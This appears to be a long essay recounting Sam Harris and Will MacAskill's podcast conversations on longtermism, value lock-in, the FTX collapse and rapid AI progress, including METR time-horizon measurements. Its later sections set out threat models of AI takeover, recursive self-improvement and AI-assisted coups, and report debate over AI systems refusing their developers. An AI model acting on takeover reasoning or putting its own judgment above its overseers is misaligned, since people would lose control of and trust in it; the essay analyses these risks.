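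Psychology is probably only part of the reason. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his own early resistance was intellectual as well as emotional, and there are serious questions about how much weight the future should get. The American jurist Richard Posner discounts future welfare by about 2% a year. At that rate, one life today counts for as much as roughly 600 million lives in 1,000 years, which is hard to accept. But if we don't discount at all, the future may outweigh everything else.

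MacAskill thinks we may give some extra weight to people alive now, because we have relationships with them and owe them things in return. He admitted he knows of no satisfactory rule for how much. Singer's pond argument raises the same difficulty, since it is hard to find a principled place to stop giving.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care, which came up in the episode, according to Summify. He asks what would happen to the meaning of our own lives if humanity had no future. Wiblin made a similar point to MacAskill, saying that if we learned humanity would disappear in 2040, cancer research and constructing lasting buildings would seem much less worthwhile. MacAskill agreed, and compared history to a relay race in which each generation takes over its ancestors' projects and hands them on.

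This makes concern for the future feel less like a sacrifice, because we already depend on there being people after us. But it supports only part of longtermism. A cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients over the next century or so, and it would hardly feel pointless if humanity lasted only another 10,000 years. Scheffler's point gives us a reason to want humanity to continue, but it does little to show whether trillions of distant lives should outweigh the needs of people now.

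### An unusual moment, and short-term politics

MacAskill's claim that the present is unusual rests mainly on economic growth. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Will MacAskill* that the world economy doubles every 20 years, which is unprecedented. This rate can't last long by the standards of human history. After 10,000 years, the economy would be more than 10^150 times its present size, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

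Fast growth brings dangerous technologies as well as useful ones, but slowing down has risks too. MacAskill worried that we might invent weapons that could kill everyone and then stagnate before we could defend ourselves. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction adds up to about 39% over 500 years. The book gives a one-in-three chance that the world tends towards stagnation this century, although by August he thought that was a little high.

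The argument from growth makes the third premise more plausible, but it doesn't prove that people today can influence the outcome, because a period can be full of change and still be hard to influence.

Political incentives make the problem worse, because politicians answer to voters and future people can't vote. One of MacAskill's proposals was an assembly of randomly chosen citizens to represent future generations. Thirty years later, a panel would judge how well the assembly's policies had worked, and the assembly members' pensions would depend on the verdict. MacAskill told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that he would love some country to try this but was sceptical that it would work.

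Patel pointed out that people with no real interest in the environment have used environmental reviews to block projects that would have helped it. MacAskill said the worry that bodies representing future people could be misused in the same way was potentially devastating. For the time being he preferred narrower measures, such as requiring dangerous biology laboratories to carry liability insurance, which would protect future people without anyone having to speak for them.

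### Value lock-in

Improving the values of future generations matters only if they would not arrive at the same values anyway. MacAskill thinks good arguments influence what people believe, but only weakly. His main example is the abolition of slavery. The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, and the Industrial Revolution could easily have begun there, but almost no one signed Dutch petitions against slavery. He thinks we might well have reached today's level of technology and still kept slaves.

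The historical evidence is suggestive at best, since we can't rerun the last 300 years. It does show that wealth and good values don't have to arrive together. But it also shows that values keep changing, which seems to count against the idea that anyone could lock them in permanently.

MacAskill argues that technology could stop a society's values from changing. Dictatorships often change course when the dictator dies, but anti-ageing medicine could keep a ruler alive, and AI systems can copy themselves indefinitely. A regime that ran on such systems might last as long as civilisation does. This value lock-in could count as an existential risk even if nobody died, because humanity would permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

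He asked Wiblin to imagine that the Romans of the second century were about to develop very powerful AI. About a tenth of the population were slaves, and the elite went to the Colosseum to watch people die, so an AI that did exactly what the Romans wanted might be a disaster. If some future computer programs could feel, the Romans would presumably have been content to own them too. MacAskill thinks our values are better than the Romans' but still very far from the best, so he would not want us to lock ours in either.

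According to Summify, his remedy is to lock in a few principles, such as tolerance, open debate and limits on power, so that everything else can keep changing. This is slightly paradoxical, and somebody would still have to choose and enforce the principles, but they at least allow people to discover their mistakes.

The next topic in the listing is the well-being of conscious creatures as the foundation of ethics. Harris set out this view in *The Moral Landscape* (2010), where he also argued that moral questions have right answers even when nobody knows them. On this view, a stable and popular world order could still be badly wrong if those living under it could be much better off, which makes lock-in a serious danger. But the view could also make lock-in tempting, since people who are sure they have found the foundation of ethics have less reason to leave the question open.

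MacAskill is less sure. He said on Conversations with Tyler that the arguments for treating well-being as a matter of conscious experience are very strong, but that he divides his confidence among several moral theories and does not call himself a utilitarian. In practice the disagreement may be small. Even if everyone accepted Harris's principle and locked it in, they would still need to work out which creatures are conscious and how to weigh one creature's misery against another's happiness. MacAskill said he had no idea whether ants are conscious or, if they are, whether their lives are good.

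### Unaligned AI

Harris and MacAskill discussed AI near the end of the episode. The worry is about unaligned AI, whose goals do not match what people want from it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that technology advances only as fast as researchers can work, so AI that does research, possibly including research on AI itself, could speed up progress enormously. Human intelligence is limited by the size of the skull, he explained, but AI systems can use more computing power and better software, so they might go from human level to far beyond it quite quickly. They might then control the future, and their goals could be ones we would find worthless.

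Such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI let everyone live, because people would have permanently lost control of their future. MacAskill objected to treating AI simply as an extinction risk. If an unaligned AI killed everyone, it would go on to build its own civilisation, and the nature of that civilisation would matter morally.

This helps explain why AI fits so well into his argument. An AI takeover could be as permanent as extinction, and the loss would include both the people who were never born and how bad the future was for whoever lived in it. The case for worrying about AI therefore partly avoids both objections to the third premise, provided that a takeover is a real possibility and people can do something to prevent it.

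According to Summify, the conversation included Stuart Russell's analogy of an advance warning from aliens, which Harris had used in his 2016 TED talk. The analogy assumes that the warning is genuine, but part of the dispute about AI was whether anything dangerous was coming.

The summary also describes a comparison with bridges. Engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of building it, and AI developers should treat safety the same way. This standard is sensible but hard to meet, because bridge builders have centuries of collapses to learn from, while the first serious failure of a very powerful AI might be impossible to undo. One of MacAskill's own suggestions was to develop systems that only answer questions before systems that pursue goals in the world, so that the safer kind could help us think about the riskier kind.

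MacAskill was cautious about timing. In 2017, people he respected had given even odds of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments, was not convinced, and pointed out in 2022 that the five years were up. But he did not conclude that AI progress would be slow. According to Summify, the episode included an expectation that within a decade chatbots would pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the episode. The last topic in the Making Sense listing is how bad we are at predicting technological change, which is a reason to prepare for human-level AI arriving early as well as late.

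In 2022, AI was a central concern for MacAskill, but he did not think a takeover was likely. He told 80,000 Hours that the book puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at "something like" 3%. He thought a takeover was about as likely to involve killing people as only taking power from them, which makes the chance of a deadly takeover about 1.5%. He put his chance of dying of cancer higher, at about 20%, and the chance of a war between great powers in his lifetime at around 40%.

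A 1.5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 120 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. Wiblin said some people put the risk of extinction in their lifetimes at 10% or more and saw longtermism as a distraction from an emergency that threatens everyone now. MacAskill agreed that reducing the risk would be worthwhile even for someone who cared only about the next century. But at his own estimates of the risk, he thought it would not be the very best use of resources unless the long-run future also counted. His case for working on AI depends more on longtermism when the risk is lower.

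## The 2024 and 2026 conversations: FTX and the turn to AI

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed three months after the 2022 conversation. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give, and MacAskill had introduced him to effective altruism. Harris had interviewed Bankman-Fried on the podcast in December 2021, in an episode called *Earning to Give*.

In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill recalled meeting Bankman-Fried, a student who campaigned for veganism, for lunch in 2012 before giving a careers talk in Boston. Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results make an action right or wrong. Most people who liked MacAskill's arguments didn't act on them, but within six months Bankman-Fried had an internship at the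 trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill thinks Bankman-Fried later gave away perhaps half of what he earned there.

Bankman-Fried then founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he founded FTX, where customers could trade cryptocurrency. Investors valued FTX at $40 billion by the end of 2021. MacAskill spent much of 2022 as an unpaid, part-time adviser to FTX's Future Fund, which funded work to reduce existential risks. In November 2022, a leaked balance sheet led customers to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. More than a million people lost access to their accounts. Three senior colleagues pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Harris's episode 361, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024), came out four days after the sentencing.

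### A long con, reckless bets or hubris

The fullest public account of the episode is a timestamped recap that a listener, JWS, posted under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to JWS, Harris offered two explanations. Bankman-Fried might have planned a fraud from the start and used effective altruism as cover, or he might have been sincere, and his ideas about ethics and probability led him to make one huge bet after another until he lost.

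Harris's evidence of reckless betting included Bankman-Fried's willingness to keep accepting Cowen's double-or-nothing bet, with a 51% chance of winning each round. Ten rounds multiply the expected value by 1.02^10, or about 1.22, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51^10, or about one in 840.

MacAskill rejected both explanations. He thought a con man would have avoided regulators and journalists, whereas Bankman-Fried wanted regulation and press attention. Bankman-Fried had also taken up the movement's ideas before it was popular, when they offered little cover. As for the bets, MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that the fraud had a terrible expected value even on utilitarian grounds, and he had found no sign of a careful calculation behind it.

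MacAskill relied on *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs against benefits. They do something borderline, get rewarded for it, and often don't think of it as fraud. The harm comes later and falls on strangers, so the usual emotional reactions don't stop them. MacAskill's own explanation was hubris. He said Bankman-Fried had kept gambling and winning, and had concluded that he knew better than everyone else.

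The case against a long con is fairly strong, although seeking regulation is also a good way to look honest. The case against reckless betting is weaker. If fraud had a terrible expected value, a competent utilitarian would not have committed it, but an overconfident one could have miscalculated it. MacAskill distinguished a miscalculated risk from a general attitude to risk, and JWS replied that ideas can shape an attitude too. Hubris also fits Harris's second explanation quite well. Someone who wins several reckless bets will probably credit his own judgement and then underestimate the risk of the next one.

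### Whether the principles survive

Neither man thought less of effective altruism's principles. MacAskill said the fraud happened in spite of the movement, whose leading figures had consistently said that the ends do not justify the means. Harris compared rejecting effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried to rejecting vegetarianism because Hitler was a vegetarian.

That comparison is too easy because Hitler's diet had nothing to do with his crimes, while Bankman-Fried went into finance partly because of arguments for earning to give. The principles don't recommend fraud, but a movement that encourages ambitious people to get as rich as possible to help others should expect some of them to cut corners for the same reason.

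MacAskill was more convincing when he denied that longtermism was to blame. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people from malaria, which is enough to tempt someone who thinks only totals matter, whether or not they are a longtermist. He concluded that good character is not a sufficient safeguard. He told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that introducing Bankman-Fried to the movement was a matter of "great shame", and that people with a lot of power need oversight and institutional checks however good they seem. In the episode he also said that the movement should be more decentralised.

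Many listeners were unimpressed. JWS described the reaction on the Sam Harris subreddit as overwhelmingly negative and thought the conversation oddly abstract, given how much evidence had come out in court. Another commenter, Stuart Buck, wanted Harris's questioning to reach "some level above zero" and asked why Bankman-Fried's luxurious life had not made MacAskill suspicious, and why MacAskill had tried to help Bankman-Fried put billions into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Others thought MacAskill still could not accept that Bankman-Fried had deceived him. MacAskill did notice during the recording that he sounded defensive, and called the code behind FTX's insurance fund fairly clear fraud.

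The complaint about Harris seems fair. Greenberg asked more of the obvious questions two weeks later on Clearer Thinking. In September 2022 MacAskill heard that FTX was raising money from Saudi investors and asked its head of engineering, Nishad Singh, whether anything was wrong. Singh, who later pleaded guilty, said no. MacAskill pointed out that the writer Michael Lewis had seen no signs of fraud either, despite free access to the company, and that employees close to the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange.

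This is decent evidence that MacAskill did not know about the fraud. It is weaker evidence that his judgement was sound, because a group of early Alameda staff had left after calling Bankman-Fried reckless, and MacAskill was in touch with them. He now sees that dispute as foreshadowing. At the time, FTX's success made it seem that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and some of the former staff were trading on FTX.

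### AI as a danger to people alive now

Near the end of the episode, MacAskill said he thought the strongest challenge to longtermism since his book came out was the possibility that AI is a near-term threat, rather than Pascal's mugging. In 2022 he had thought that reducing AI risk would be the very best use of resources only if the long-run future also counted. If the danger is large and close, it may be the best use even without counting the long-run future.

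A donor with $1 billion can save 200,000 people with bed nets. If AI could kill all eight billion people now alive, the same money would do as much good by lowering the chance of that by one in 40,000 (200,000 / 8,000,000,000). This calculation counts only people alive today. MacAskill similarly told Mounk that, for people alive today, work on global catastrophic risks "may rival bed nets", though the evidence is much less certain.

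Nobody knows whether $1 billion would buy that much safety, and this uncertainty matters a great deal. But judging what works is an ordinary problem, and a person can take it on without deciding what we owe to people in a million years. The near-term argument therefore makes longtermism's most disputed premises unnecessary for the cause that many longtermists care about most, though it doesn't refute longtermism.

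The two views can still lead to different recommendations. Within decades, most people now alive will die of something that advanced AI might cure, so someone who cares only about them might accept a considerable risk to get advanced AI sooner. A longtermist has more reason to wait, because extinction would eliminate the distant future, while a 20-year delay would barely affect it.

### Recovery, shrimp and politics

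By episode 467, on 30 March 2026, Harris and MacAskill spent only a few minutes on FTX. MacAskill called the scandal a huge hit to the movement but said that growth had returned. His best guess was that annual funding for effective nonprofits had risen by about 50% in a year, to nearly $2 billion. Membership of Giving What We Can was growing by 20–30% a year, and more people were coming to conferences. If these figures are right, the scandal did not stop people from giving. They don't show whether the movement's reputation has recovered, and MacAskill said the movement was perhaps less in the public eye.

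Harris did not defend factory farming, but his first worry was that when philosophers argue that the treatment of shrimp may be humanity's worst atrocity, ordinary people declare "ethical bankruptcy" and go back to caring about their families. He expected the same reaction to claims that digital minds suffer, whether or not the claims are true, and said that even the Dalai Lama would not be able to weep for such minds.

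MacAskill is not convinced by the shrimp argument either, but he defended the people who take such ideas seriously, citing the early Quakers. They opposed slavery when most people found that laughable, and many were also pacifists and vegetarians. MacAskill proposed a division of labour in which some groups build broad coalitions and others try to discover what we are getting wrong. He would not mind if people took up effective giving without adopting the rest of effective altruism.

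The example of the Quakers supports MacAskill's argument less than he suggests, because we mostly remember the moral eccentrics who turned out to be right. It also supports Harris's a little, because the British abolitionists campaigned first against the slave trade, not for everything the Quakers believed. But Harris was making a claim about persuasion, and pledges have grown despite the shrimp arguments, which is some evidence against his claim.

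Harris also objected that a preference for measurable results makes effective altruists overlook politics and the media. He imagined a project to persuade Joe Rogan and similar podcasters to question Donald Trump sceptically before the 2024 election. Trump won by about 1.5 points and then cut American foreign aid. Harris cited a projection in *The Lancet* of about 14 million deaths from the cuts by 2030, then divided it by ten in case it was exaggerated. The result, 1.4 million, is about four times the 340,000 lives that MacAskill said all donations through GiveWell had saved.

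So Harris is right about the scale. But he chose his project after seeing the result, and a donor would have had to pick those podcasters in advance, work out how to influence them, and expect the other side to respond. Measurability is also not quite the issue, since effective altruists already fund AI safety and pandemic preparedness, where success is very hard to measure. The public recording stops before MacAskill answers, but according to a machine-written summary of the full Making Sense episode, he said that effective altruism does not require people to fund only what they can easily quantify.

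### The forecast on AI and the measurements since

MacAskill recalled on Making Sense that when he wrote *Doing Good Better*, people regarded AI risk as science fiction. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had once doubted that we live at an unusually important time, partly because technological progress had been steady for a century. He then informally compared how well people who reasoned this way and people who extrapolated more specific trends had predicted events. The second group did better on COVID, solar power and AI, so he moved towards their view, though he admitted that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, mostly did not share it.

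By 2026 MacAskill was basing his argument on trends rather than abstract claims about how agents behave. Developers use more computing power every year, and better algorithms get more out of it. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four to six months. At the time, AI could do tasks that take a person a few hours, and MacAskill expected it to do tasks that take about a week a year later, and about a month the year after that.

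The measure he was using comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. A system with a one-week horizon therefore fails half of the week-long tasks it tries.

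MacAskill's starting point was probably too low. More than three weeks before the episode came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If that horizon doubled every four to six months, it would reach 40 hours, a full work week, between October 2026 and January 2027.

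That is roughly what happened, though models reached week-long tasks about four months earlier than MacAskill had said. METR published new measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. The exact length is still uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, it also found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours could be as short as 17 or as long as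 92.

Progress was less impressive on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those from AI companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

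MacAskill's claim was about software tasks, whereas these results would undermine a forecast that AI could soon replace whole professions. He is frightened of the moment when AI can automate AI research. That could start an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability as AI improves AI.

Part of this feedback has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Evidently AI can speed up research a good deal without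 good judgement, presumably because people still choose what to work on.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback. If each unit of improvement allows AI to produce half a unit more, one unit of outside progress eventually becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two units. Progress is then twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. If each unit keeps producing more than one further unit, each round is bigger than the last. So the doubling at Anthropic is compatible with either outcome.

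Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, drew a similar distinction. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moved strongly towards expecting fully automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. Better AI researchers still need computing power for their experiments, so a shortage could slow them down. Mowshowitz was more alarmed and thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

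### After the intelligence explosion

The second half of episode 467 is available only to subscribers, so this account reconstructs its themes from MacAskill's own writing and interviews, mainly those of 2025 and 2026. A machine-written summary of the full episode helps to show which themes came up but may have details wrong.

MacAskill worries that institutions will not keep pace with technology. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. He would welcome economic growth of 10% a year, but he expects an intelligence explosion to be too fast and recommends slowing it down.

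One danger is that a few people could take control. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. MacAskill pointed out on Clearer Thinking that a single person could in principle command automated forces, which would make coups more tempting and dictatorships more stable. Such a regime could also cause the value lock-in that he and Harris discussed in 2022.

This makes the character of AI systems a political question. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a handful of people at AI companies are deciding how these systems would behave during a constitutional crisis or an attempt to seize power. A perfectly obedient AI would help with a coup. An AI that might refuse needs some values of its own, which makes it harder to tell whether its resistance comes from the values its developers intended or from a fault in its training.

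MacAskill wants something in between, with broad and uncontroversial aims, such as keeping power widely distributed. He took the case for pure obedience seriously, since an AI with no goals has no reason to seek power. But AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of people with goals, so an AI built without goals might pick some up anyway. He also suggested making AI systems risk-averse, unlike Bankman-Fried, so that one with the wrong goals would prefer a guaranteed share of what it wants to a gamble on taking over the world.

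Income would be the next problem. People live on wages and on returns from what they own, and most own little. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Mounk raised a related political worry, that a government funded by oil revenue does not need a prosperous middle class and can ignore its demands, and that AI revenue might have the same effect.

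According to the summary, MacAskill proposed "universal basic resources", under which everyone would own a share of something valuable, such as resources in space. Ownership seems more secure than a cash payment that a government could stop at any time. But it is secure only while courts and police enforce it, so the proposal works only if nobody has already seized power.

MacAskill thinks we should aim for what he calls "viatopia". He defined it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He rejects utopianism because nearly every past utopia now looks awful. He also rejects solving urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and we would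 need some way to rank them. MacAskill thinks a society can pursue things that would help it towards almost any good future, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see the value of a good education. His examples include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

Viatopia has an obvious appeal for someone who fears value lock-in, but it does not avoid lock-in entirely. MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so people would still have to choose which arrangements to make hard to change. Viatopia also leaves open the most urgent choice, whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. MacAskill faults protopianism for not settling this choice, but his own provisional list includes both abundance and safety without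 specifying how much of one to give up for the other.
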